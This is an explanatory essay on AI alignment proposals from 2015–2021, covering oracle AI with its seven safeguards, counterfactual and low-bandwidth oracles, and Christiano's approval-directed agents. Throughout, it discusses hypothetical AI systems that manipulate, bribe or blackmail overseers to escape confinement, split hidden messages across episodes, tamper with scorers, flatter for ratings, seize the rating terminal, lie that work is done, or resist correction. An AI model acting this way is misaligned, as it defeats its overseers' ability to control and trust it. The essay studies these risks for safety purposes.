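# From question-answering oracles to AI alignment researchers: the proposals of 2015–2021

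## Oracles, their seven safeguards, and the plan to ask one for a safe successor

An oracle is an AI system designed only to answer questions. The idea is part of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, even once the systems are more capable than the people in charge of them. Many early writers saw an oracle as a way to benefit from a very capable machine without letting it act freely in the world, and some hoped to ask it how to build a more powerful successor that would be safe. Between about 2015 and 2021 researchers moved away from this idea, first proposing approval-directed agents (systems that take whatever action a human overseer would rate highest) and eventually arguing for letting AI systems do much of alignment research themselves. The later proposals are easiest to understand by comparison with oracles, because each keeps some of the restrictions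 that were supposed to make an oracle safe and gives up others.

### A few terms from machine learning

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, large mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training means adjusting those numbers, usually by gradient descent, which nudges each one in the direction that lowers a measured error called the loss. In supervised learning, the loss measures how far the system's output is from a correct answer, or label, that somebody has supplied. In imitation learning, the label is whatever a person did, so the system learns to produce the move or sentence the person would have produced in the same situation.

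In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions and receives a number called a reward, rather than being shown correct answers. Training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. An episode is the stretch of activity over which the reward adds up. The method's great strength is that it can find solutions no human would have shown the system, but some of those solutions may get the reward without doing the job, for example by pleasing or misleading the person who gives it.

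A goal-directed agent chooses actions for their expected effect on some outcome in the world. If it pursues the wrong outcome, it has a reason to resist correction, because correction would make that outcome less likely. Much of the worry about oracles is that a machine built to answer questions might turn out to be such an agent, with answers as its only means of action.

### Oracle, genie, sovereign and tool

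The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the standard vocabulary in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which sorts very capable AI systems into four types. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group summary written the same year, defines three of them. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own in the world to pursue objectives that may be very long-range. Bostrom defined the fourth type, the tool, as a system "not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour", as quoted by a reader under the companion summary, *Superintelligence 16*.

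Bostrom saw no obvious way to rank the types by safety. Each could more or less do the work of the others. An oracle can write the blueprint for whatever a genie would have built, and a genie ordered to answer questions is an oracle. He also thought an oracle could be either a tool with no goals or a full agent constrained to do nothing except answer questions. A pocket calculator is an example of the first kind, and is already a superhuman oracle for arithmetic.

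Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for tools in 2012, in a passage that *Superintelligence 16* reproduces. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the user the best one. According to Karnofsky, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. The agent then executes that action, while the tool displays it with its likely consequences and the user decides whether to act on it. He argued that since programmers can separate calculation from execution in most or all modern software, they could do the same with a far more capable system.

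Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had rejected the premise some years earlier in *Dreams of Friendliness*. He argued that a system able to produce superintelligent answers has to decide what to find out, which lines of thought to follow and how to improve its own code. Those decisions require some standard of better and worse, so the system already has goals while it is working out an answer.

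*Superintelligence 16* contains a distinction that narrows this disagreement. A program might search for a plan that would produce a lot of paperclips, or for a sentence that would lead to a lot of paperclips once its user heard it. Searching for sentences favours deception, while searching for plans does not, because a plan's score does not depend on whether any user would agree to it. Yudkowsky may therefore be right that a strong answerer must optimise something, but it would still matter a great deal whether that includes the answer's effect on its reader.

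The dispute continues, though the systems that prompted it are gone. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) accepts that high capability without agency is possible in theory, but it classes a question-answering language model that interacts with a persistent world as an agent. Such a model can act only through text, and it has less control and a narrower channel than other agents, so on this view an oracle differs from them in degree.

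### The seven safeguards

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom wrote an early systematic study of oracles, *Thinking inside the box* (2012). They examined ways to control one, from physical containment to allowing only "yes" or "no" as output, and judged that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous. Other writers proposed further restrictions before and after the paper. All these proposals can be grouped into seven safeguards by what they restrict.

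1. **Answers only.** The system produces answers and takes no other action. This deals with the plainest danger, a capable machine with a faulty goal that moves money, runs equipment or copies itself.
2. **Confinement.** Its operators cut the system off from networks and physical equipment. Answers only describes how the system should behave; confinement is there in case it behaves otherwise.
3. **Narrow channel.** Each answer carries little information, for example one item from a fixed list. That leaves little room for a persuasive speech, or for a design with a hidden function.
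4. **Separate episodes.** Each question stands alone, with no memory carried over and no reward from later events. Otherwise the system could spread a harmful message across many harmless-looking answers, or accept a poor score now for the sake of better ones later.
5. **Counterfactual scoring.** An answer earns a score only in cases where nobody reads it, so influencing readers earns nothing. The targets here are manipulation and the self-fulfilling prophecy, a forecast that comes true because people heard it.
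6. **Human decision.** A person reads the answer and decides whether to do anything with it. This is the display step in Karnofsky's account of a tool, and it stops a bad plan from going straight into effect.
7. **Limited questions.** Users may ask only about certain subjects, or only certain kinds of question. The danger is partly misuse, since a perfectly honest oracle would also be honest with a terrorist, and partly that some questions invite harmful answers or cannot be scored.

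Limiting the questions is the easiest of these safeguards to picture in existing software. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) describes "domain-specific oracles", whose capabilities are more limited than those of a general oracle. A flaw in such a program is not inherently risky while people use the program only within its domain. It may become risky when the program is part of a larger, more general system, which could exploit the flaw to manipulate the user.

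Confining the system and limiting it to answering questions are the oldest safeguards on the list, and Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, explain why they are insufficient. Even a perfectly confined system can affect the world through what it tells people, and it might trick, bribe or blackmail them into giving it more control. There is little evidence that this would work on a careful supervisor. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention informal role-playing games in which one person played the oracle and persuaded another to release it surprisingly often, but these were only games between humans.

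They avoided the empirical question by assuming the worst. In their model, the oracle picks one output from a set. Most outputs end the episode, but at least one, labelled *e*, leads to the oracle's release, which brings the highest reward available. Any system that maximises reward will therefore pick *e*. The designers do not know what *e* says or how it works, but they do not need to if they can make it unavailable or worthless. They can try to make it unavailable with a narrow channel, or worthless with counterfactual scoring.

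### The low-bandwidth oracle

A low-bandwidth oracle has to choose its answer from a list that people have drawn up in advance and believe to be safe. The number of bits a single choice can convey is at most the base-2 logarithm of the list's length. A yes-or-no answer conveys at most one bit, and a choice from 1,000 answers conveys at most about 10. At one bit per letter, a common rough estimate for English text, 10 bits is the information in a ten-letter word.

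The list supplies half of the question and the reward supplies the rest. Armstrong and O'Rourke's example is a list of companies and a reward of

(|L| − r) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of companies and r is the rank, by stock performance over the following week, of the company that the oracle named. The best performer earns 1 and the worst earns 0, so the oracle has in effect been asked which stock will do best.

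But people read this answer before the week is over and may buy the stock because of it. So Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend "top answer preserving" questions, whose best answer remains the best after the oracle gives it. The worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely by naming it. A narrow channel limits the harm a self-fulfilling answer can do but does not remove the oracle's incentive to give one.

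It also depends heavily on keeping episodes separate. Suppose the designers trust any message of up to 5 bits and want to ask a question with 1,024 possible answers. They might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. If they can check the first half and settle its reward before asking for the second, this causes no problem. But if they can only judge the two halves together, each oracle can contribute a half that is safe alone but forms a dangerous 10-bit message with the other, and both can collect the reward for escaping.

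### The counterfactual oracle

Counterfactual scoring puts no limit on the length of the answer. With some small probability a random process hides the answer from everyone, an event that Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. An automatic system then waits to see what happens in the world and scores the hidden answer for accuracy. In all other cases the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only afterwards do people read what it produced. If E is the erasure, the reward is

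R′ = I_E × R,

where R is the ordinary score for accuracy and I_E equals 1 when the answer was erased unread and 0 when it was not. The expected reward is therefore the probability of erasure times the expected accuracy *given* erasure. The probability is a constant that the oracle cannot alter, so making it small shrinks every possible reward in the same proportion and leaves the best answer where it was. The escape answer *e* now earns nothing, because *e* works only on readers, and the oracle earns nothing in any case where it has readers.

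Armstrong and O'Rourke score the oracle with a proper scoring rule, which gives the highest average score when the forecaster reports its true expectation. A common example is the negative of the squared error. Under such a rule, the oracle reports the value it expects the quantity to take if nobody sees the forecast.

Suppose the erasure rate is 1% and people ask the oracle 1,000 questions. About 10 answers (usually between 4 and 16) go to the scoring system, and people read the rest. The oracle learns only from the scored answers. To collect 1,000 of those, the users would have to ask about 100,000 questions, or raise the erasure rate and lose more of the answers they wanted.

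Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this design in a small experiment, training a simple neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a forecast was erased unread, the company made a fixed profit, which ranged from 0 to 25 across the companies. If the public read the forecast, the profit became 70% of its original value plus 60% of the forecast. A company due to make 6 would make 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. The network's error on erased forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not, because it was predicting the profits companies would make if nobody read its forecasts.

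The same formula shows what an ordinary forecaster would do if its score depended on published forecasts. For the company due to make 6, the forecast that comes true is 10.5 (70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5). A forecaster rewarded only for accuracy would therefore announce a number 75% higher than the company would otherwise have made. The counterfactual oracle avoids steering the world this way, but gives up some accuracy about what actually happens. The network in the experiment is too small to manipulate anyone, and the experiment checks the arithmetic of the incentive without testing how a capable system would respond to it.

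Whether the lost accuracy matters depends on the question. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks about future risks wants to make the prediction false, and so needs to know what will go wrong if nobody hears the warning. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion about incentives by drawing two linked copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they do not. The reward depends only on the second. Because no path leads from the actual world to the reward, the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world.

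That argument concerns the reward as specified, which a trained system may not pursue. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, restates the design as supervised learning in which a random draw determines, after the system has answered, whether the answer is used for training. If the system cannot predict the draw, it cannot behave well for the scorer and badly for readers. This advantage is limited when scoring is rare. If 1% of answers are erased, a fault that appears in one answer in a thousand would reach the scorer about once in 100,000 questions, and readers would see it 99 times as often.

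Wei Dai thought the 2017 paper's description of its designs as both safe and useful was wrong or misleading, and listed several unsolved problems. Training might produce a system that pursues something other than its score on the current question (the problem of inner alignment). The oracle might foresee a hostile party gaining control of the scoring machinery and give answers that suit that party. Even an honest but imperfect prediction of a human might amount to predicting a human-like agent with inhuman values. In the comments on the post, Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, added that the scorer is a physical device in the same world as the oracle, so a system searching for high scores may find ways to tamper with it. Wei Dai came to agree with much of this. Training would have to produce a rather unnatural kind of agent, one that minimises its error while treating the correct answer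 as beyond its influence, even if it could break out and change that answer.

### Asking the oracle for a safe successor

Much of this work rested on the hope that an oracle would be needed only temporarily. In *Re: Passive AI*, a December 2005 message to the SL4 mailing list, Bostrom argued that a wise asker could ask questions whose answers made the next steps safer. For example, people worried about a particular difficulty in building a friendly AI could ask for advice on it. An unwise asker might ask something dangerous, but Bostrom presumed that such a person would otherwise build an unsafe, world-transforming AI directly. Persuading developers to ask a few wise questions first might also be easier than persuading them to build a friendly system from the start.

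In this bootstrapping plan, developers build an oracle before they build anything that acts on its own. They apply as many of the safeguards as they can, then ask the oracle how to give a more capable system the right goals and how to test whether they have succeeded. People study the answers and, if satisfied, build the successor.

*Oracle AI*, a page on the community site LessWrong, gives the standard objection that a superintelligent agent can have a deep impact through even a small channel, so it is safe only if its goals are fully compatible with human ones. Anyone able to specify such goals could build a friendly AI directly, without the oracle. The two 2017 designs partly answer this objection because neither requires a specification of human values. They try to make manipulation impossible or of no benefit to the oracle, whatever its other qualities. But they achieve that only for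 questions whose answers can be put on a list or scored by a machine, and the bootstrapping plan depends on whether questions about alignment meet either condition.

Armstrong's *Contest* (2019) publicly offered $1,000 for questions that would be both safe and useful to ask an oracle, and gave an example of his own. A funder has a million possible AI safety projects to choose from. A low-bandwidth oracle names one, and the funder supports it along with another picked at random. The oracle is rewarded if, after a year, the funder judges that its choice did better. The scheme is ingenious, and it leaves a question with no objective answer to human judgement. But the oracle's answer takes about 20 bits, twice as many as a choice from a list of 1,000, and only names a project that people had already thought of.

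Wei Dai's entry came closer to having an oracle produce research. The counterfactual oracle would predict the best posts to appear on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical work in the field, over some future period. In an erasure, nobody sees the prediction, researchers write their posts as usual, and a program measures how closely the prediction resembles the posts that readers ranked highest. Otherwise, people read the predicted posts straight away and save the time it would have taken to write them. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest* (2020), the best ideas for the counterfactual oracle all had it report what humans would have achieved if they had done the work.

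One participant saw a danger in any long answer of this type. The prediction describes a world in which the oracle stayed silent. If people in that world build an unfriendly AI, it may write some of the text that the oracle is predicting, and could use that text to gain power in the world where people read it. Chains of such predictions, each relaying a message from further in the future, would let the AI influence people decades earlier. Another participant answered that an AI would have to give up something in its own world to help itself in another. The first participant later concluded that pausing the use of oracles after every erasure would break the chains. Neither point rules out an AI gaining influence through a single prediction.

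### Why alignment questions strain the safeguards

The most obvious problem is length. At one bit per letter, a research paper of 40,000 letters contains about 4,000 times as much information as a choice from a list of 1,000. Nobody could list the acceptable papers beforehand, so asking a question such as "how should we train a safe successor?" means giving up the narrow channel. Asking for the paper 10 bits at a time helps only if people can verify each fragment before they request the next. The two 5-bit oracles have the same problem.

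Checking answers is harder still. A counterfactual oracle can usefully report whether a medical treatment works only if someone tests the treatment when an erasure occurs and gives the result to the scorer. Similarly, an oracle that rates designs for a successor would need people to build some of those designs and see how they turn out, and a bad result would be the disaster the arrangement is meant to prevent. Asking the oracle to predict what human researchers would write avoids this experiment, but then it can only deliver human work early, mistakes included. Its score depends on how closely its answer matches what the researchers would have written, whether or not that is true.

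Human decision also lacks a check. *Superintelligence 15* considers a genie that previews its plans for approval and finds that the preview helps only in a middle range of cases. The machine can't describe the whole future in a short conversation, so it has to summarise, and the person will learn of a fatal detail only if the machine already suspects that it might matter. Someone reading a long answer about how to build the next AI system is in the same position. Any strict version of limited questions would also rule out that subject.

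Someone who receives a research proposal from an oracle will want to ask follow-up questions, such as what a term means or why a step holds, but Armstrong conceded in his announcement that neither of his designs permits long discussions to clarify terms. In a contest entry, the researcher Evan Hubinger tried to allow some of this discussion. In an erasure, a human would answer the original question and could consult the oracle on smaller questions along the way, and the oracle would be scored on how well its hidden answer matched the human's. Another participant asked whether the oracle might then shape its smaller answers to make the human's final answer easier to predict. One reply was that an oracle that did so would already care about more than its current question, so the attempt to keep episodes separate would have failed from the start. The discussion did not settle the matter, because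 the oracle's smaller answers can influence the human answer against which it is scored.

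## Approval-directed agents: choosing the act an overseer would rate highest

A person who receives a long answer from an oracle has to judge it, and may not be able to. In December 2014 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed making that judgement part of how the machine chooses its actions. *Approval directed agents*, which he republished in 2018, describes a human overseer called Hugh and an approval-directed AI agent called Arthur. Before acting, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the one with the highest expected rating.

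In symbols, Arthur chooses the action a that maximises

E[R(a)],

where R(a) is the rating from 0 to 1 that Hugh would give after reflection, and E is the average over Arthur's uncertainty about that rating.

Arthur looks for the action Hugh would approve of, rather than one that brings about a specified outcome. A goal-directed agent in charge of a company's profits would look for whatever action leads to the most profit, whereas Hugh's approval may depend on profit along with much else. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarizes Christiano's hope that this approach can keep many benefits of goal-directed systems while avoiding some of their worst pitfalls.

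### The lesser of two abilities

The agent, Arthur, takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and the overseer, Hugh, so the less able of the two limits how good Arthur's decisions can be. In chess, Arthur plays the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the moves that win. If Arthur could predict Hugh perfectly, it would do exactly what Hugh would have told it to.

Christiano gave several reasons why Hugh might want such an agent anyway. The rating is hypothetical, so Hugh can oversee many Arthurs while he does something else. The imagined Hugh can also have assistants, powerful computers or the benefit of hindsight, and can spend hours on a decision that Arthur has to make in a second. And he can rate smaller decisions than a person normally would. In chess, for example, he might rate each choice about which line of play to examine next, instead of the final move. A system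 that makes billions of such choices, each as well as Hugh could with careful thought, might play far better than Hugh. Finally, Hugh could use one approval-directed agent to help him oversee a stronger one, an idea later proposals developed much further.

About a year later, in *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano described more exactly what the overseer needs to know. Judging a whole future might take more wisdom than humanity has, but judging an AI system's action takes only what the system itself knows. In his example, an agent called Arthur must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond, and its evidence makes box A 70% likely to be the right one. Hugh, the overseer, needs only the same evidence and enough time to see that it favours A. If he lacks the evidence, he may prefer box B, and Arthur will then take B even though it considers A more likely. The overseer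 needs to know little to judge a weak system but more as the system becomes more capable, and Christiano left open whether people with AI assistants could keep up.

### Three ways to build Arthur

Christiano did not know what a very capable AI system would look like inside, so he assumed a black box that did the hard part and asked what program would turn it into Arthur, the approval-directed agent.

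The easiest box to work with is a question-answerer that can give a probability for any sentence in ordinary language. For each action, the program queries it for the rating Hugh would give if he understood the current situation and had a few hours to decide. The program then carries out the action with the highest expected rating. This first version of Arthur is therefore an oracle whose answers are executed without anyone seeing them first, unlike those of Karnofsky's tool. The method is practical only for a short list of actions, since choosing among all possible 20-bit messages would take about a million questions. The programmer can replace Hugh with a wiser overseer simply by changing the description in the question.

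The box at the other extreme can judge only mathematically exact statements, such as whether a certain algorithm returns a certain output. Somebody would then have to write Hugh's considered approval as an algorithm. Christiano had sketched definitions of this sort but was hesitant about them. He expected real systems to fall in between, sharing some human concepts but not all.

Christiano was even less comfortable with the third box, a learner that sees only rated examples. It is the closest of the three to present-day machine learning. Arthur keeps a statistical model of its observations and of Hugh's ratings, and at each step it takes the action with the highest predicted rating. Hugh can later rate any action at any earlier time, including actions Arthur did not take. Christiano claimed that Arthur would not try to manipulate these ratings, unlike AIXI, a theoretical agent that does whatever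 leads to the most reward.

Suppose Hugh would normally rate an honest report 0.7 and a flattering one 0.6, but flattery puts him in a good mood, which adds 0.2 to every rating he gives. A reward-seeker flatters, because flattery would earn 0.8 and honesty 0.7. Arthur compares the ratings Hugh would give both reports in the same mood. The honest report wins either way, by 0.7 to 0.6 in Hugh's usual mood and by 0.9 to 0.8 in a good one.

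The protection weakens if the manipulation changes the order of the ratings. For example, an action might give an intruder control of the rating terminal, and the intruder might rate that action 1. Arthur's choice then depends on whether it expects Hugh or the intruder to enter the ratings, which depends on what it expects itself to do. This is a self-fulfilling prophecy like the published stock tip, except that Arthur is forecasting its own behaviour. Christiano noted that Arthur might respond to fraudulent ratings as soon as it expected them, and that its response might give somebody the chance to enter them. He would not have used this version where the stakes were high.

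### The bridge

Even with a perfect predictor, Hugh has to decide what his ratings mean. In Christiano's example, Arthur can drive across a bridge or take a detour. Arthur thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. The table compares two rules Hugh could use. Under the first, he rates the best action 1 and everything else 0. Under the second, he always rates the detour 0.995, a figure chosen here for illustration.

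| Hugh's rule | Action | Bridge holds (99%) | Bridge collapses (1%) | Expected rating |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Only the best act earns 1 | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Only the best act earns 1 | Detour | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Ratings reflect the harm | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Ratings reflect the harm | Detour | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

Arthur crosses under the first rule. Each of Hugh's ratings identifies the best action in hindsight, but the rule counts a collapse as no worse than a wasted detour. The second rule makes a collapse 200 times as bad as a detour (a loss of 1 against 0.005), so Arthur takes the detour unless the risk of collapse falls below 0.5%.

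Christiano suggested both this kind of graded rating and having Hugh rate actions by what Arthur knew at the time. Under the second remedy, crossing would earn a high rating only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe. Christiano thought Hugh should probably do both, and that this would be easier if Hugh understood what Arthur was considering and why. Either way, the ratings have to reflect how bad different outcomes are and how likely they looked. Nobody has to write a goal into Arthur, but Hugh does much of the work of specifying one when he rates actions.

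### When the ratings are wrong

Christiano argued that approval-directed agents fail gracefully. If Hugh, the overseer, is apathetic and rates actions after only a quick look, Arthur, the agent, will be half-hearted too. It will not pursue a distorted version of Hugh's values with all its intelligence, as an agent with a slightly wrong goal might, and it will not hide the mistake unless Hugh approves of hiding it. Likewise, if Arthur is cleverer than Hugh expected, the result is that some of its best plans go unused.

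This argument holds only if Hugh's mistakes make Arthur less useful but not dangerous. Apathy may well have only that effect, but the first rule in the bridge example made Arthur dangerous. Hugh was paying attention and Arthur predicted him well, yet a car still ended up on a bridge that might fall. Over 100 such bridges, the chance of at least one collapse is about 63%. Arthur has no hostile purpose in these cases, and somebody may notice the pattern and change the rule. So the claim is plausible if it means that errors seldom produce an agent that works against its users, but it is too strong as a claim about how much damage an error can do.

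Christiano himself raised an exception, in which Hugh's description of the overseer accidentally picks out some other intelligent being. That being would have reason to approve of actions that look sensible to Hugh, because otherwise Hugh would notice the error and fix it. The system would then behave well until Hugh could no longer correct it. Christiano thought a botched description of Hugh was more likely to describe nothing in particular than a rival of similar intelligence.

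The real Hugh might change too if he reflected for a very long time. He might come to care less about the real world or become convinced that he was living in a simulation. Christiano preferred to ask what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk under normal conditions, a situation close enough to ordinary life for his answer to be predictable.

### No goal to lock in

A goal-directed system with the wrong goal may never correct it. Christiano argued that approval-direction involves very few commitments that could become permanent in this way. In an unforeseen situation, the agent, Arthur, does whatever its overseer, Hugh, would approve of in that situation. Arthur can also change its own reasoning, or even its overseer, if Hugh would approve of the change.

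In the simplest case, an approval-directed agent shuts down if its users would rate that highest, even if it calculates that it could serve them better by staying on. Similarly, an agent trying to learn more about its user might consider taking his brain apart to study it, but it would reject the plan because even an agent of limited intelligence could predict that he would disapprove.

Critics replied that it is easier to teach a machine what people want than which actions they approve of, because human behaviour supplies so much evidence about human goals. In *learn policies or goals*, Christiano answered that the two methods work together. He asked the reader to imagine trying to please an alien overseer. A sensible start would be to watch the aliens, infer what they value and help them get it. An approval-directed agent could do the same with people, but it would treat the inferred goal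 as an approximation and could depart from it if it predicted that people would object to the consequences.

Christiano also thought the approach could avoid committing to a decision theory, a rule for how a rational agent should choose. Philosophers disagree about the rule in Newcomb-like problems, where somebody has predicted a person's choice and arranged the payoffs accordingly. If one of the current theories had repugnant consequences, he argued, the overseer would disapprove of acting on them. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) examines this setting. A decision theory can affect the agent's choice both when the overseer judges how good an action is and when the agent works out which action will score best. Christiano's argument covers the agent's reasoning only if the overseer would notice a bad choice and mark it down.

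The design does fix at the start who the overseer is and how the agent predicts him. Christiano accepted that the system inherits its stability or instability from the overseer. He regarded this as an advantage, since a sensible overseer will want to become wiser and will approve of a better successor. But a careless overseer can approve of a worse successor, who will then judge the next change.

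### Approval on the inside

All of this assumes that Arthur has no goals of its own. But predicting Hugh is hard, and Arthur might run a calculation in order to improve its prediction, which is goal-directed behaviour. Christiano considered this probably the most important question for further work.

His answer was to make the internal decisions approval-directed as well, so Arthur would run the calculation because Hugh would rate running it highly. *Abstract approval-direction* gives each internal decision i a separate rating function Vᵢ, and contrasts this with choosing every internal step for its effect on the rating of the final action. He preferred the separate functions where feasible. They are especially attractive when Hugh makes mistakes. An agent that maximises his rating of the final action might search for something harmful that he would misunderstand. An internally approval-directed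 agent would first have to decide to begin that search, and Hugh would give a low rating to searching for ways to fool him.

The regress has to stop somewhere, because checking whether Hugh approved of moving data from one register to another would itself require moving data. At that level, a program simply follows its next instruction. Christiano pointed out that goal-directed programs also depend at the lowest level on instructions and rules of thumb that somebody chose because they usually help. He also gave an example of how approval might guide an internal choice. He had recently written a function that used a mediocre rule of thumb to choose between two methods for the next step of an optimisation. He could instead have labelled some cases "use method A" or "use method B" and trained a model to predict his label, or to ask for more labels when it was unsure.

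That works because he understood both methods and could say which he wanted. In a large neural network, nobody can identify most of the internal decisions, let alone rate them. The 2014 essay discussed this problem as black-box search, a search through possible agents that tests only their behaviour. Christiano wrote that such a search would give little control over the selected agent's internal workings, and that an agent with high approval in every test might not seek approval elsewhere. He thought at the time that AI was unlikely to arrive this way, but training a network by gradient descent on its outputs is quite close to what he described. He later came to believe that such training could probably produce approval-directed agents. Internal approval is then a goal of the training, which may not achieve it.

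### An agent that still maximises

Many readers of the proposal noticed that Arthur takes the highest-scoring action, much as any goal-directed agent does. IssaRice's *Possibility of act-based agents* collects these doubts, including one reader's complaint that approval-direction might reduce to the same maximisation "with the same sort of problems". It also suggests that the best way for an agent to predict its overseer might be to create goal-directed processes inside itself, which could eventually overpower the approval-directed part.

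Christiano stated the main objection himself in *In defense of maximization*. Approval is a proxy for good consequences, and a proxy is least reliable at the extremes. The highest-rated action might be one that Hugh, the overseer, is especially likely to misunderstand, or an argument that exploits his weaknesses. In an extreme case, a proposal might compromise his computer when he views it and take control of the ratings.

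This problem gets worse as Arthur compares more actions. Suppose every action is really worth 0.5, but Hugh's ratings contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, and Arthur can predict the errors. The highest-rated of 10 actions will be rated about 0.65 on average, and the highest-rated of 1,000 about 0.82, but either will still be worth 0.5. This happens without any manipulation, because Arthur picks the action that Hugh overrates most.

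In the version Christiano was defending, a person reviews a small fraction of the system's actions beforehand, and the system carries out the rest without review. It chooses every action to get the highest rating if that action is reviewed. This is nearly the reverse of counterfactual scoring, which scored the oracle only when nobody read its answer. Because the score here comes only from reviewed actions, the system can raise it by influencing the reviewer.

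Christiano had four replies. The first was that people approve of actions, which leave far less room for perverse solutions than the space of outcomes does. The second was that the overseer can call on other AI systems of similar ability while judging, for example by having two of them argue for rival proposals. The third was to have slightly weaker systems look for flaws in the rating process beforehand, since some attacks would do their damage before anyone could respond. The fourth was that an internally approval-directed agent would not look for such attacks.

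The first reply is weaker when each action is larger. A robot that chooses how far to turn a wheel has little opportunity to deceive. A single action that consists of writing a 40,000-letter research proposal gives Arthur as much room to mislead as an oracle's answer of the same length. IssaRice makes the related point that Christiano sometimes treats something as broad as helping the user stay in control as a single action. The second and third replies depend on helpers that do not share the agent's faults, and the last depends on the internal design that nobody yet knows how to train. Christiano did not think the objection was fatal, and said he had no credible concrete scenario in which maximising approval was especially problematic. He still wanted systems that did not use their ingenuity to exploit their users.

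### The easy and hard problems of wireheading

The alignment researcher Abram Demski put the proposal in a wider context in *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018). Demski divided wireheading (getting a high score by interfering with whatever produces it) into two problems.

The easy problem, in his account, is that a standard reinforcement learner predicts the reward it will receive, so it has a reason to alter the device that sends the reward. An "observation-utility" agent solves this by evaluating plans with its *current* scoring function. A plan to rewrite the function so that everything scores 1 gets a low score, because it would achieve nothing that scores well under the current function.

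In the hard problem, the score depends on what a human wants or says, so the agent can manipulate the human instead of tampering with the machinery. Approval-direction tries to solve this in the same way, by having the human as he is now evaluate plans. Suppose an agent could leave a job undone and persuade Hugh that it was finished. An agent that predicts Hugh's later verdict would expect him to be satisfied. If present-day Hugh judges the plan before the agent acts on it, he would see that the agent plans to lie to him.

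Demski thought this dealt with the hard problem but introduced others, chiefly how to trust the learned model of Hugh's judgement and how such a system could compete with one that plans ahead. Another example in his essay, in which a system learns to recognise bridge-building from cases people have labelled, shows why trusting the model is hard. The idea "whatever the people labelled as bridge-building" will always fit those cases at least as well as the intended idea, and no further labels can separate the two. Likewise, a model of what somebody entered as Hugh's rating will fit the examples at least as well as a model of his considered approval, and the first model would make seizing the terminal look attractive.

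### Pride and the imagined Hugh

To make approval-direction practical, Christiano's later work relied on iterated amplification, which trains an AI system on the work of a person and several copies of the system. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI that would learn somewhat like the brain, does not think this method would work very well. In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (March 2026), he tries to keep the idea of an approval-directed agent without using iterated amplification.

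Byrnes's evidence is human pride. Suppose Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty, and so Alex is proud of being honest. Alex would love to have Hugh's approval, and could perhaps get it by tricking Hugh into thinking him honest. But as soon as Alex thinks of this plan, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it, so the plan feels bad even if he is sure it would succeed. Byrnes attributes this to "Approval Reward", a hypothesised part of the brain's innate reward system that makes people feel good when they see themselves as the kind of person someone they admire would want them to be.

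In Demski's terms, the imagined Hugh evaluates the plans, which protects the real Hugh from manipulation. Byrnes argues that approval-direction is more than a theoretical idea because it already occurs in beings with general intelligence. The example supports that claim, but it is weaker evidence that the arrangement is reliable, since people sometimes deceive those they admire. Byrnes grants that Alex might go ahead if other motives outweighed this one.

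He leaves two difficulties open, close to the two that Demski named. A person thinks of several plans a second, or millions a year, and useful AI systems might need billions or trillions of evaluations. No human can provide that many, so the agent needs a learned substitute for Hugh, whose judgments may differ from the real Hugh's. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a study of a method that trains agents on an overseer's approval of single steps, found this to be a practical obstacle too, and identified building reliable models of approval as the remaining engineering problem. In a comment on Byrnes's post, a reader doubted that imagined approval could stay accurate, because nothing in the arrangement would correct it if it drifted away from what is actually good. Byrnes replied that he was studying the human case for what it might teach and had no alignment plan to offer.

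The other problem Byrnes raises is a loss of ability. An AI system inventing new kinds of nanotechnology would use concepts its overseer had never encountered, so a faithful imitation of the overseer could not evaluate its ideas. Christiano's limit of the lesser ability would then apply within the AI system itself. Byrnes writes "I don't know!" about whether the human example shows a way past either problem.

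### What happens to the oracle's safeguards

Approval-direction drops the first safeguard, which limited the AI to giving answers. Arthur, the agent, can drive a car or change its own code, provided Hugh, the overseer, would rate the action highly enough. Every action still has to win approval before it happens, as an oracle's plan would, but Arthur now usually predicts Hugh's decision instead of asking him. This spares Hugh from reading a long answer under time pressure, but it also removes his chance to notice that something is wrong.

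In Christiano's design, Hugh can give his highest rating in high-stakes situations to the action "consult Hugh", even when Arthur already knows what he wants. Arthur will then also ask the real Hugh when it wrongly believes it knows, as long as it recognises that the stakes are high.

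## Act-based agents: judging the next step instead of the final outcome

Christiano grouped together three designs, each of which predicts something different about its user, as act-based agents, a name he credited to Yudkowsky. An approval-directed agent takes the action its user would rate highest. An imitation learner takes the action the user would tell it to take. A narrow value learner works out what the user is currently trying to do and takes the action the user would prefer. All three serve the user's preferences about the next action and leave the user to decide where a series of actions should lead.

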